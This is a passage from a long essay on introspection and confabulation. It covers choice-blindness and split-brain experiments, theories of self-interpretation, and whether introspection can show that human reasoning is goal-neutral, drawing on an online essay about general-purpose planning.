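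Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett argue that choice change is the better interpretation of at least some cases, especially moral and political ones. They think we should believe people who sincerely say what they prefer unless we have a good reason not to. People do change their minds, they say, so it isn't reason enough that Jonas said the opposite a few minutes ago. They also point out that people act on their new preferences. In one experiment, people who later chose again between the same two faces tended to pick the one they had mistakenly defended as their choice. The philosopher Dominic Lopes had already suggested that these people came to prefer a face because they believed they had chosen it.

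The political experiments give this view only partial support. A few minutes after people missed a swap, 73% of their answers in the first experiment and 67% in the second were on the new side of the scale. So in about three cases out of ten, a person who had just accepted the opposite opinion was back on the original side or had no clear view. It seems more likely that many of these people had never changed their minds than that they had changed them twice within minutes. A week later, fewer than half of the answers were on the new side.

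Even a lasting shift doesn't show that Jonas had changed his mind before he explained himself. He might have first wrongly assumed that he was against homework help, then looked for arguments to support that view and found them convincing. In that case, the choice error would have caused the choice change. To distinguish this from an earlier change of mind, researchers would have to find out what he thought after he saw the false mark but before he defended it, and asking him might change the answer.

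Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett say that choice change does not threaten self-knowledge if self-knowledge just means being right about one's current attitudes. It would be a threat only if self-knowledge also required stable preferences that others could not easily manipulate. The two interpretations also call for different precautions. Someone prone to choice error needs to keep better track of what he chose, while someone prone to choice change should be more suspicious when other people tell him what he chose.

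Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett also doubt that people in these experiments are confabulating reasons for their choices in the usual sense, since a confabulator normally knows what she chose and is wrong only about why. This is a fair point about Jonas's reasons for his present opinion, because if he has come to think that homework help is a waste of money, that may be his true reason for opposing it. But if he says this is why he put his mark at 25, he is explaining something he never did, so his explanation is false whether or not he has changed his mind.

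## Split-brain patients and the interpreter

Split-brain patients can be wrong about why they made a choice even when nobody has tampered with the record of what they chose, as happened in the choice-blindness experiments. Surgeons have cut these patients' corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the brain's hemispheres, to treat their epilepsy. One hemisphere may then cause a choice while the other, which controls speech, has no information about why.

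### What the surgery separates

The operation is meant to stop seizures from spreading from one hemisphere to the other. It seems to change everyday life surprisingly little. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about split-brain patients, reports that the patients mostly behave normally in social situations and say they feel unchanged. The effects appear mainly in tests that give information to only one hemisphere.

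It is fairly easy to show a picture to only one hemisphere. When a person looks at a dot, everything to the left of the dot goes to the right hemisphere, and everything to the right goes to the left hemisphere. This is true of each eye, so experimenters flash a picture to one side of the dot, rather than covering one eye, and remove it before the patient can look straight at it. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, seated their patient about a metre from a screen and showed each word for 100 to 150 milliseconds.

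In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech. Each hemisphere controls the fingers of the opposite hand, although either can move both upper arms. Suppose an experimenter flashes "key" to the left of a dot the patient is looking at and "ring" to the right. A typical patient says he saw "ring", while his left hand picks out a picture of a key. He does not pick the key ring with either hand, as the philosophy blog post *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* points out.

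### Snow, a chicken claw and a shovel

The most famous explanation by a split-brain patient came from a boy known as P.S. At about age two, he had severe convulsions that started in the left side of his brain. He then seemed to develop normally until he was ten, when the seizures came back and no treatment could control them. Surgeons cut his whole corpus callosum in January 1976.

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the test in their 1978 book *The Integrated Mind*. They flashed a snow scene to the left of the dot and a chicken claw to the right, then asked P.S. to point to the small pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken, which went with the claw, and his left hand to a shovel, which went with the snow. But when they asked why he had chosen the shovel, P.S. said you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

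The patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had seen the picture of the claw but not the one of the snow. He could see the shovel and his own hand pointing at it, so he had to connect the shovel with chickens or admit that he had no explanation. Gazzaniga writes in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) that the answer came "quick as a flash".

If P.S. meant that he had pointed to the shovel because of the chicken shed, he was confabulating. But in a matching game, "why did you choose the shovel?" sounds a lot like "how does the shovel fit?", and a shovel does fit with chickens, because it can be used to clean out their shed. So P.S. may have been justifying his choice rather than saying what caused it, like Bortolotti's Swati, who had no view about what had caused hers. Even so, he seems to have assumed, falsely, that he had chosen the shovel to match the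 claw.

He correctly explained that he had chosen the chicken because of the claw, but anyone who had seen the claw could have given the same explanation, so his answer doesn't show that he had observed himself choosing. Both of his answers are what we would expect if he explained his choices by looking for a link to the only picture he could name.

### Commands that only the right hemisphere received

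Other tests avoid the matching problem by flashing a command to the right hemisphere. The textbook publisher Macmillan Learning (2024) describes a patient who sees the word "Walk" and gets up. If someone asks where he is going, he says he is going into the house to get a Coke.

He seems simply to be mistaken about why he got up, since he would not have done so without the command. But he might have begun to want a Coke once he was walking towards the house. Then he would be right about where he was going and wrong only about why he had set off. It would be useful to know whether such patients come back with a drink.

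Very few patients can take this test, because the right hemisphere has to understand the command. The review *Cerebral Lateralization and Specialization in Human Central Nervous System* reports that P.S. and V.P. could take it but J.W., L.B. and N.G. could not. Gazzaniga wrote in 1998 that the first three patients he and his colleagues studied had been unusual, and that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language. The shovel test needs only pictures, so many more patients could take it, but in his article Gazzaniga describes one patient's answer and does not say how many times the experimenters asked for explanations or how often they got a false one.

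### Do patients ever say "I don't know"?

Split-brain patients do not always make up an answer when they lack one. When experimenters flash a picture to the left of the point where patients are looking and ask what it was, they usually say they saw nothing rather than guess. But Macmillan Learning's textbook says that a patient who has followed a hidden command does not reply "I don't know" when asked why.

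*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient called TJ who gave a similar answer. When the experimenters blindfolded her and put an object in her left hand, she repeatedly insisted that she felt nothing there, and she did not invent an object. She was wrong about her hand, because when they touched its fingers in another test, she could show them where with her left thumb.

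Another well-known patient, "Joe", drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left. According to de Haan and colleagues, his comments on the drawing showed a complete absence of insight into why he had made it. That could mean he gave a wrong reason or none at all.

Nisbett and Wilson's account would explain why patients invent reasons more readily than pictures, since a causal theory can suggest why someone might want a shovel but not what an experimenter has just flashed on a screen. Patients can also answer "nothing" when asked what they saw, but when asked why they pointed at something, they can hardly deny having pointed. If Keeling is right that people feel obliged to give reasons for their attitudes, a patient may feel a similar pressure when an examiner asks why he acted.

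Researchers could measure this pressure by telling patients beforehand that they may do things for reasons they cannot name, and that "I don't know" is a good answer. If P.S. had still mentioned the chicken shed, it would be much harder to attribute his answer to the pressure of being asked for a reason.

### Gazzaniga's theory of the interpreter

Gazzaniga and LeDoux concluded that the left hemisphere contains a system, which they called the interpreter, that makes up explanations for whatever the person does. Gazzaniga thinks it constantly looks for order and reasons, even where there are none. He thinks it evolved because a creature that asks why something happened can cope better the next time.

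Gazzaniga supports the theory with experiments on memory. People who have studied some material often claim to remember things that were not in it. In split-brain patients, the left hemisphere makes many of these false reports, while the right gives a much more accurate account. He argues that the left hemisphere makes these errors because it forms a general idea of what happened and then accepts anything that fits it.

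He also describes a guessing game studied by George Wolford. A light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom the rest of the time, in random order, and the player has to predict where it will appear next. Someone who always says "top" will be right 80% of the time. Most people instead try to work out the sequence. If they say "top" on 80% of trials but cannot tell which trials those should be, they will be right

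0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

or 68% of the time, which is how well people actually do. Rats tend to settle on the top. So does the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient, while the left goes on looking for a pattern. When experimenters ask patients why, they always have a theory.

These results fit the idea that the left hemisphere goes beyond the evidence, but they do not all concern self-knowledge. A woman who wrongly thinks the light follows a pattern is still right about herself if she says she was looking for one. One system might produce the false memories, the imagined patterns and the chicken shed explanation, but they could also come from separate systems that happen to depend on the left hemisphere.

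In a more recent example, TJ had to arrange coloured cubes to match a pattern. With her right hand, which her left hemisphere controls, she could not even form a square, and after some effort she said something was wrong with her vision. She then completed five of six patterns with her left hand and made a mirror image of the sixth. Bekir and colleagues suggest that her remark came from the interpreter, but they call the observation anecdotal, and she tried only two patterns with her right hand.

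TJ may have been closer to the truth than this suggests. In experiments Gazzaniga describes, patients judged whether an illusory rectangle was fat or thin. Both hemispheres could do this in the simple version, but only the right could when the rectangle seemed to lie behind other shapes. If TJ's left hemisphere could not take in the arrangement of the cubes, then "something wrong with my vision" was a reasonable description of the problem, since she had no way of knowing that her eyes were fine.

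Gazzaniga also concludes that the brain is a collection of specialized devices, not a general problem-solver in which every part can do anything. He suggests that the interpreter may make people feel unified despite this specialization. On his view, a system that supplies explanations could also supply the woman's feeling that she uses one ability for shopping, chess and party planning. But he also reports that the surgery does not seem to affect problem solving, which the left hemisphere can apparently manage without the right. So the specialization of the hemispheres does not show whether the left hemisphere uses one mechanism or several to solve different problems.

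### The right hemisphere also draws inferences

If the interpreter is a special system in the left hemisphere, the right hemisphere should be much worse at explaining things. Gazzaniga calls the right hemisphere truthful and literal. But P.S.'s right hemisphere must have used some knowledge of what shovels are for to match one to a snow scene. In another test, experimenters flashed "fire" and then "arm" to a patient's right hemisphere, and his left hand drew a rifle, apparently combining the words into "firearm" instead of depicting each one literally.

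Paul Corballis, who worked with Gazzaniga on the illusory rectangles, later wrote about a "right-hemisphere interpreter" for visual and spatial information. Inferring that a shape continues behind another is a kind of interpretation, but it is very different from explaining why you got up to fetch a drink.

The hemispheres' explanations are hard to compare fairly when only one hemisphere can speak. If P.S.'s right hemisphere had been the one that could speak, the experimenters might have heard an equally confident story about why his right hand had chosen a chicken to go with the snow.

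Researchers could have tested whether P.S.'s right hemisphere also invented reasons, since it could spell. LeDoux and colleagues asked him questions aloud with the key words missing, flashed those words to his right hemisphere and gave him Scrabble letters for his answers. He spelled his own name, his girlfriend's name and the day of the week, mostly with his left hand. They could have used the same method to ask why he had pointed to the chicken. J.W. could also have been tested, because he began to speak from his right hemisphere 13 years after his operation. If patients invented reasons just as readily with either hemisphere, they would still be confabulating, but it would be misleading to say that the interpreter belongs to the left.

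### Few patients, and unusual ones

The theory relies heavily on a few patients with long-standing epilepsy. Myers (1984), in a thesis from the California Institute of Technology, acknowledges these worries but argues that the patients' brains were probably representative of normal ones. They had no significant damage apart from the surgical cut, and their hemispheres had developed their usual specialties before surgery. Each patient's two hemispheres also make a good comparison, because they have had the same life and education.

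That defence works less well for P.S. His seizures began when he was about two, on the side of the brain that normally handles language. This may be why his right hemisphere developed the unusual language skills that made the command tests possible. LeDoux and colleagues wrote that his case showed what can exist, "rather than what necessarily exists normally".

Still, matching a shovel to snow doesn't require an unusual right hemisphere, and P.S. used his left hemisphere to explain his choice in the shovel test. It is hard to see why childhood epilepsy would make someone cite the wrong picture when explaining a choice, unless it also made him more inclined to bluff. The small number of patients weakens claims about how often people give such mistaken explanations more than it weakens the claim that they can give them at all.

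### How divided are these patients?

The shovel story depends on P.S.'s left hemisphere having had no information about the snow. But information can still pass between the hemispheres after the surgery, through smaller connections that survive or through the patient's own behaviour. Researchers call the second route cross-cueing. For example, a slight eye movement might reveal where a picture had appeared.

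Joe once did something similar visibly. Experimenters flashed a digit to his left and had him guess it aloud. After each guess, his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the digit was higher or lower, until he said the right one.

Cross-cueing is a reason to be careful with patients' correct explanations. A man who follows a hidden command to walk can notice that he is walking and guess that somebody told him to. But cross-cueing does not explain why P.S. was wrong. If any cue about the snow reached his left hemisphere, it did not stop him from talking about chickens.

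In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues argued that split-brain patients are less divided than textbooks suggest. A patient could report where something appeared anywhere in his field of vision, whether he answered aloud or with either hand. He matched pictures better on the left and matched words to pictures better on the right, but how he responded made no difference. Pinto and colleagues inferred that perception was divided while control of the body remained unified. In a later paper, *Visual integration across fixation*, they found that a patient no longer combined information from the two sides automatically but could still do so deliberately, and they concluded that the conscious mind stays whole.

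Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied that cross-cueing could explain the 2017 results, since patients have had years to learn it. Others pointed to the surviving connections beneath the cortex. In a joint review, de Haan and colleagues, including Pinto and Volz, write that the evidence is insufficient to decide whether a split-brain patient has one conscious mind or two. They also suggest that when early patients said they saw "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they saw something but could not say what it was.

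Bekir and colleagues, including Gazzaniga, have since found clear signs of division in three patients with a completely surgically severed corpus callosum. A fourth patient, BT, still had about a centimetre of it at the back. In one test, the experimenters touched a finger of one hand out of the patient's sight, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. Guessing would give 20% to 25% correct.

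| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| NR | fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | about 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

TJ's results are hard to dispute, but some of the other patients' results rest on very few trials. NR named three of five objects held in the left hand, and BT named four of five. The statistical test grouped NR with the divided patients and BT with the undivided ones, although their scores differed by only one object. But BT showed no sign of division on any task, including ones that researchers had expected to depend on the missing fibres. Some patients with a similar remnant had shown partial deficits when tested within months of surgery, so Bekir and colleagues think BT's brain may have reorganized itself in the six years or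 so after his.

Whether these patients have one mind or two affects what their mistakes show about introspection. LeDoux and colleagues thought that P.S. had two. For example, when they asked what job he would pick, his right hemisphere spelled out "automobile race", but he usually said aloud that he would be a draftsman. A boy with one mind who loved cars might also have given both answers at different times. But if P.S. did have two minds, the one that talked about the chicken shed was explaining somebody else's choice. It could no more introspect the reason for that choice than Anna's friend could introspect Anna's, so its mistake is no evidence about how well people observe their own choosing.

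If P.S. had one mind, his mistake about the shovel is much stronger evidence against introspection. The snow would have influenced his own choice, and he left it out of his explanation, like a participant in Maier's experiment who left out the swinging cord. So the case against introspection is stronger if split-brain patients are less divided than Gazzaniga has usually claimed.

### From split brains to intact ones

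Gazzaniga thinks that everybody has an interpreter and that surgery only exposes it. He may be right that healthy people have one, but it is much less certain that their interpreters have as little information as P.S.'s did.

Suppose someone asks a man whose phone is dead why his wife is late, and he says the traffic must be bad. We learn that he guesses when he hasn't heard from her, and perhaps that he doesn't always mention that he is guessing, but not what he would say if she had called to tell him she had missed her train.

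In an intact brain, the corpus callosum carries information between the hemispheres. A healthy person shown the snow and the claw could name both, so she would not need to invent a reason involving a chicken shed. P.S.'s explanation resembles those of healthy people only if they, too, often lack the information that would correct them. That could happen if information about the process behind a choice never reaches the systems that control speech, on either side of the brain. Nisbett and Wilson believed something like this, and some of their participants did leave out influences they had met moments earlier. But the evidence for it has to come from people with intact brains, because split-brain cases show what people say when the information is missing, not how often it is missing in everyone else.

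The information could also arrive and go unused. The study by Sagana and colleagues suggests that a healthy person may give a plausible story even when she could have given a better answer. P.S.'s case can't show whether this happens either, because as far as anyone knows he had no better answer available. A patient like BT might be more informative. If he explained his choice in the shovel test by the snow, that would show that a centimetre of fibres is enough to replace the guess with the right answer.

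The examiners knew about the snow, so they could explain P.S.'s choice of the shovel better than he could. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, by contrast, the choosers described their own priorities better than observers who had watched every choice. We would not expect that if healthy people usually understood their choices as poorly as P.S. understood his.

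## When stated reasons are accurate and when they are invented

P.S. could not have known that he pointed to the shovel because of the snow. People choosing between homes, by contrast, could see a labelled table of everything that was supposed to matter. Most of the other cases fall between these extremes.

| Case | Question | What the person lacked | Delay | Plausible false reason at hand | Accuracy |
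|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical stockings | Why is this pair the best? | Any hint that order mattered | Almost none | Knit, weave | Nobody named position |
| Memorized word pairs | Why did you give that answer? | Any hint that a pair had prompted it | Almost none | "Tide is the best known" | Almost nobody named a pair unprompted |
| Swinging cord | How did you get the idea? | Any hint that the cord had prompted it | Short | A useless clue, for some | Just under a third named the cord when pressed |
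| Job applicant's intelligence | How did each fact affect your rating? | Little | Short | Few | Correlation of .94 |
| Job applicant's other qualities | The same | Any reason to expect surprising effects | Short | Several | Correlations of −.31 to .14 |
| Daily moods | What affected your mood? | A running tally | Up to two months | Common beliefs about moods | Far from the estimates |
| Homes and films, weights | How much did each feature count? | Little | After 100 choices | Few | Average correlations of .57 to .86 |
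| Homes and films, method | How did you choose? | Perhaps a clear view of the method | After 100 choices | Other sensible methods | 35% to 47% fully right |
| Swapped photographs | Why did you choose this face? | A true record of the choice | Seconds | Features of the wrong face | 13% of swaps noticed at once |
| Altered political answers | Why do you hold this view? | A true record of the answer | Minutes | Familiar arguments | About half corrected |
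| Split-brain patient's shovel | Why did you choose it? | The snow scene | Almost none | The chicken shed | Wrong |

The last column mixes different measures, so it can't rank the cases exactly. Noticing a swapped photograph, for example, is not the same as knowing why you chose the original.

### What the accurate reports have in common

People explained their choices most accurately when the real influences were easy to notice and were sensible reasons for the choice. They were least accurate when the influence seemed irrelevant, when an experimenter had falsified the record, or when surgery had cut off the information.

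This does not show that hidden influences are common. Nisbett and Wilson point out that some effects probably exist only because people are unaware of them. A shopper who knew she favoured whatever she saw last would try to correct for it, and the effect would shrink. So psychologists who look for surprising influences will mostly find ones that people don't notice.

A plausible false reason also seems to make errors more likely, as Maier's useless hint did. Delay matters less than we might expect. Some of the worst errors came within seconds, while people who chose between homes accurately described their priorities after a hundred choices. A later study failed to replicate White's finding that immediate reports were more accurate. The people who kept mood diaries did badly after two months, but they had a much harder question to answer. Waiting can make someone forget an influence she noticed,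 but it makes little difference if she never noticed it.

Training can produce accurate reports without any introspection. Nisbett and Wilson found some of the best evidence of accuracy in studies of stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, whose stated priorities partly matched their judgments. The match was often poor, and Vogel cites a correlation of only .34 for 13 stockbrokers. But brokers learn rules about which figures should count and could recite those rules before seeing any stocks. Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking each broker in advance what would matter to him, or asking what mattered to a colleague. If those answers predicted his choices just as well, his report would not be evidence that he had observed himself choosing.

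### Thinking aloud

People can also report their thoughts while working on a problem. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that psychologists had wrongly dismissed this method along with much less reliable ones. On their account, people can put into words what is in short-term memory, which holds the few things they are attending to, perhaps four familiar items at a time. If asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer the answer.

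Suppose a woman multiplies 17 by 45 in her head. She multiplies 45 by 7, carrying a 3, and gets 315, then adds 450 to get 765. If she thinks aloud, a listener will hear most of these steps. But if she adds 3 and 4, the answer comes to her from memory, and she has no steps to report. Practice has a similar effect on longer tasks. Ericsson and Simon compare a practised skill to a compiled computer program, which runs faster but no longer makes its intermediate results available.

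Some thoughts are easier to report than others. If the woman is saying numbers to herself, she only has to say them out loud. If she is picturing them, she must first find the words, which may slow her down but should not change how she does the sum. But asking her to explain herself can change how she works, because she then has to think about things she would otherwise have ignored.

Ericsson and Simon therefore recommend that people report their thoughts during a task, or immediately after a short one. The experimenter should ask what they were thinking on that occasion, not how they usually do such tasks, and should avoid suggesting an answer. Someone who says "yes" when asked whether he had a particular intermediate goal may only be agreeing. If he mentions the goal unprompted, and it fits the problem and his other moves, he probably had it in mind.

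Few of the studies in the table met these conditions. On this account, the shoppers and the word-pair students gave wrong answers because the experimenters asked them about something they had never attended to. This is plausible, but it could excuse any wrong answer unless researchers can establish separately what a person was attending to. The account is stronger where researchers can check what people say against their behaviour, as in the card-sorting experiments Vogel mentions, where most people's decisions followed the rule they said they were using.

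Thinking aloud also reveals what people are thinking more readily than how they came to think it. The professor who solved Maier's problem could have said "monkeys" as he pictured them, but that would not have told Maier what made him think of monkeys. This may be why, in MacCoun's experiment, thinking aloud did not make people significantly better at naming what had influenced their ratings.

The psychologist Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, objects that thinking aloud leaves out too much. He trained people to notice what they were experiencing whenever a beeper sounded, and to describe it without explaining it. They sometimes needed half an hour to describe one second, and they often reported words and images occurring together, which a single stream of speech can't easily convey. Speech may well miss a lot, but half an hour gives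 people time to embellish, and nobody else can check the details.

### Self-knowledge as interpretation

One explanation for the pattern in the table is that people learn about their own minds the same way they learn about other people's. Vogel reviews several versions of this interpretive view. The social psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people infer their attitudes partly from their behaviour, and that someone whose inner feelings are weak or unclear is in virtually the same position as an observer. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argued that children learn to recognize a given mental state in themselves and in others at the same age, as we would expect if they applied one theory to everyone.

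The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks people are directly aware of images, inner speech and bodily sensations, but have to interpret these to find out what they believe, want or have decided. Vogel gives the example of someone who hears a political speech and thinks "that's an interesting proposition". The listener is aware of the words, but they could express approval, polite disagreement or sarcasm, and she can't tell from them how much the speech will affect her vote. One objection is that she surely knows whether she is being sarcastic. Carruthers would have to reply that she works this out too, so quickly that it feels immediate.

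Irrelevant cues can affect what people say about themselves. In studies that Vogel reviews, people who nodded for an unrelated reason reported more confidence in their opinions of an argument, and people reminded of their own environmentally friendly or unfriendly behaviour changed how they described their environmental attitudes. The reminder should have made no difference if they were just looking up a stored attitude. But nodding might have actually increased people's confidence, rather than misled them about it.

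Healthy people can also use information that they don't report. Wilson and Dunn describe joggers who said a hill was steeper after a long run than they had thought before it, but who could still tilt a board to match the slope as accurately as ever. This evidence concerns perception rather than choice, but it makes it less surprising that something could influence a person's choice and be missing from her explanation.

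The interpretive view easily explains why people's mistakes are so reasonable and why observers often make the same ones. It can also explain why choosers described their priorities better than observers did in the 2025 study. Someone looking at a tiny kitchen may feel disappointed, which gives her evidence that observers lack. But many participants had weighed several features, and their feelings would have to be very informative to reveal how much each feature counted. The more such evidence the view allows, the harder it is to distinguish from the view that people have some direct access to how they choose.

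### Brain activity during invented explanations

Vogel tested the interpretive view by scanning the brains of 57 people while they chose between faces and silently explained their choices. On some trials, the chosen face was swapped for another before they explained it. He compared the trials on which people missed a swap with those that had no swap.

When people explained a choice they had not made, they showed more activity in a network used for thinking about other people's minds, including parts of the medial prefrontal cortex and the area where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet. They also showed more activity in areas associated with checking memories and with deliberate control. No area was more active when people explained their real choices. Vogel argues that if people used a special introspective mechanism for real choices, it should have appeared in that comparison. Further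 comparisons suggested that both kinds of explanation used the network for understanding others. He tentatively concludes that people interpret themselves in both cases, but have to work harder after a swap.

The results don't rule out direct access. People might remember something about their real choice whether or not the experimenter has swapped the face, and Vogel's comparison would cancel out activity common to both cases. The extra activity might also have little to do with explaining oneself. Participants who vaguely sensed that something was wrong might have been wondering what the experimenter was doing. Vogel points out that every invented explanation in the study followed false information, which probably conflicted with what people remembered. To separate the effect of inventing reasons from that of false information, researchers would need to scan people who invented reasons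 without having been misled.

The extra activity was entirely on the right side of the brain. This fits poorly with Gazzaniga's theory that the interpreter is in the left hemisphere, although it doesn't show that the left hemisphere was uninvolved.

### Some direct access, with guesswork to fill the gaps

The main alternative is that people have direct access to some of their mental states and guess when that access fails. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed that people have a monitoring system that detects some of their own beliefs, and that they can also interpret themselves as they would interpret others. On this view, a woman who says size mattered most to her may be reporting something she detected, while a shopper who cites the weave to explain a choice between identical stockings is guessing.

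Vogel objects that many attitudes are not stored in a form that such a system could read. Supporting a political party, for example, may be a generalization from many past judgments rather than a sentence stored in the brain. This is a good objection to the idea that people read their attitudes from a list of beliefs. But a person might still be able to detect something simpler, such as how strongly an option attracts her at that moment.

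This view fits the 2025 results well. It also fits choice blindness, because people often know what they originally chose but don't use that knowledge when they have a photograph in front of them.

Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables*, tried to measure both direct access and guesswork. Thirty people watched a superimposed face and spiral and chose which one to attend to. A computer guessed their choice from their brain activity, then showed them the object it had guessed or, a quarter of the time, the other one. Participants knew this feedback could be false. They reported which object they had attended to and how sure they were.

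The reports matched the computer's guess 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% after false feedback. They also matched more often when the brain signal for one object was much stronger than the signal for the other. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine inner evidence with outside cues, and rely more on the cues when the inner evidence is weak or inconsistent.

People who received false feedback were more confident when they agreed with it than when they contradicted it. Rebouillat and colleagues call these reports confident confabulations, but many of them may have been true. The computer was right only about 78% of the time during training. When it misread someone's choice, the "false" feedback showed her what she had actually attended to. She would have agreed confidently and correctly, but her report would have been counted as a confabulation. If the computer was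 wrong in 22% of trials, such cases could make up about half of the 43% of reports counted as confabulated. The researchers checked whether misreadings could explain the link between signal strength and accuracy, but that doesn't settle whether they explain the difference in confidence. Misreadings alone can't explain why true feedback produced more matches than false feedback, so the feedback probably influenced some reports.

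Direct access is harder to reconcile with Maier's participants, who had seen the moving cord less than a minute before they thought of the pendulum. It is also hard to reconcile with the students who denied that their dislike of a teacher had affected their opinion of his accent. They presumably knew that they disliked him but didn't notice the effect of the dislike. A defender can reasonably reply that people have access to their feelings but not to what those feelings cause. But this concedes that people lack access to much of what they want to know when they ask "why?"

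### Why an invented reason feels like an observed one

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that introspection does not feel like judging which explanation is most plausible. They attributed this partly to people mistaking their thoughts for the processes that produce them and rarely discovering their errors. People also sometimes explain themselves better than an outsider could, which makes it seem as if they can observe their own mental processes.

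An 18-year-old who says he enjoyed a party because of the loud band is probably right, while a 40-year-old might expect the band to have spoiled it. Nisbett and Wilson think the 18-year-old may simply know what people his age like. Someone else may know from experience that he hates it when strangers slap him on the back. Each has information an outsider may lack, but neither needs to have observed what caused his reaction. Nisbett and Wilson also suspect that people are frightened by the idea that a well-informed outsider could know the workings of their minds as well as they do.

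Kozuch and Nichols (2011), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, asked how much access people think they have to their own mental processes. In one of five experiments, 99 students rated two statements on a seven-point scale. They tended to agree that, if they paid attention, they could usually see what led them to a decision (5.5 on average), but agreed less that they could see what led them to feel an urge (4.7).

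Other students read about the shock and word-pair experiments, but not what the original participants had said about themselves. They expected people in the shock experiment to know that they had blamed the pill for their symptoms (5.2), but did not expect someone who had memorized "ocean-moon" to know that the pair had made her think of Tide (3.2). Kozuch and Nichols excluded the half of the students who could not explain the experiment they had read about.

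A further experiment suggests why people make this distinction. Participants read about a game in which players gave away more money when the top of the screen had a webcam or a drawing of an eye. Participants were more likely to think the players would know about the webcam's influence than about the drawing's. Unlike the drawing, a webcam gives players a reason to be generous, because another person may be watching. Kozuch and Nichols conclude that people expect to be aware of an influence when it looks like part of their reasoning.

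That expectation is close to the pattern in the table, since people report sensible influences better than senseless ones. Kozuch and Nichols still think people overestimate their access to their decisions. Their most direct evidence is that students wrongly expected people in the shock experiment to know they had blamed the pill. But the 1966 experiment did not establish that those people had blamed the pill, so the students' mistake may have been about what happened rather than about introspection.

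Kozuch and Nichols suggest that if people do overestimate their access, the cause is an "illusion of explanatory depth". The term comes from the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who asked people how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. People gave themselves high ratings, then lowered them after trying to explain in detail how the devices worked. Their ratings did not fall after they explained how to bake cookies or retold the plot of a film. Rozenblit and Keil thought that seeing a device's parts makes people feel they know how the parts work together.

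A decision also seems to have visible parts. Anna can remember picturing her walk to work, wanting more free time and deciding to accept the job. She can easily connect these into an explanation, but she gets no sign if she has left something out. If the comparison with zips and toilets is right, trying to describe exactly how the picture and the wish led to her decision should make Anna less sure that she knows how she decided. Kozuch and Nichols did not test this, but researchers could easily do so by asking people to rate how well they understand a recent decision before and after explaining it step by step.

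## Can introspection show that human reasoning is goal-neutral?

Anna claims to know how she made one decision. The woman who spent her Saturday on shopping, chess and a surprise party claims more, because she thinks a single ability did all three jobs. If she is right and other people are like her, then human reasoning is goal-neutral, and other intelligent beings might well reason in the same way. In steps, the argument is:

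1. I seem to aim one reasoning ability at any goal I have.
2. My reasoning works the way it seems to me to work.
3. So human reasoning is goal-neutral.
4. Humans are generally intelligent.
5. So general intelligence is goal-neutral, or at least tends to be.

The second step needs the most defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often think introspective knowledge is especially secure, perhaps even immune to sceptical doubt. That is plausible for knowing that we have a headache, but much less plausible for knowing how we reason.

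The last step would be weak even if the second were true. Humans are one species with one evolutionary history, so they could show that a generally intelligent being can have goal-neutral reasoning, but they are poor evidence of what is typical.

### How much depends on the shopping trip

The essay by johnswentworth uses the shopping trip to illustrate his view that people plan mostly by working with constraints, such as a full calendar. The more common picture is that they think up whole plans and throw out the bad ones. He gives no recording or experiment to support his view. Since he considers the shopper's reasoning mostly subconscious, his list of steps is a theory of how she might plan, not a report of what she observes. Readers may find it convincing because it sounds like something they would do, but people also accept plausible theories about themselves that are false, so their agreement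 is weak support.

Not every reader agreed. Leon Lang commented that chess players sometimes do think up possible moves and then examine the best ones. He remembered the champion Magnus Carlsen saying that he searches fairly exhaustively in some positions, and that this takes effort. In reply to a related point, johnswentworth wrote that trying out options is fine once a big problem has been reduced to small ones. Perhaps planning differs between people, or between occasions for the same person. But if introspection revealed how planning works, we would expect less disagreement about it.

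Introspection may also have entered the argument indirectly. The essay compares human planning to A*, a standard route-finding method that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which routes to explore first. In a comment, johnswentworth suggests that people invent such methods by thinking about how a human would solve the problem. If so, we should expect the method to resemble what planning feels like, and the resemblance is weaker evidence about how people really plan.

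But most of his case does not depend on introspection. Benito's employers and users could see that he found the housing and shipped the books. Problem relaxation demonstrably works in software. A maze-solving program, for example, can ignore the walls, measure the straight-line distance to the exit and use it to decide where to look first. The same shortcut helps with many destinations, which supports the essay's claim that shortcuts tend to depend more on the surroundings than on the goal.

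The essay also argues that planning is recursive. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner might first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. It has to accept this new goal even if its only final goal is to reach Seattle. A single planner that can call on itself in this way is also simpler to specify than a separate planner for every goal, and johnswentworth thinks both evolution and the training of AI systems favour compact designs. Another commenter, Ivan Vendrov, found the recursion argument persuasive for some kinds of system but thought the compactness argument was wrong for current machine learning.

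The recursion argument gives a good explanation of why a mind with few final goals would still need to take in many temporary ones. But Sacramento and Seattle are the same kind of goal, since both are destinations. A planner that can find a route to any town might be useless for chess, so a mind could use recursion within each kind of problem and still have several planners.

A reader could therefore reject the shopping trip as evidence and keep most of the essay's argument. The essay would still offer reasons to expect general-purpose search in humans, and some evidence that they behave as if they have it.

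### Four claims in one explanation

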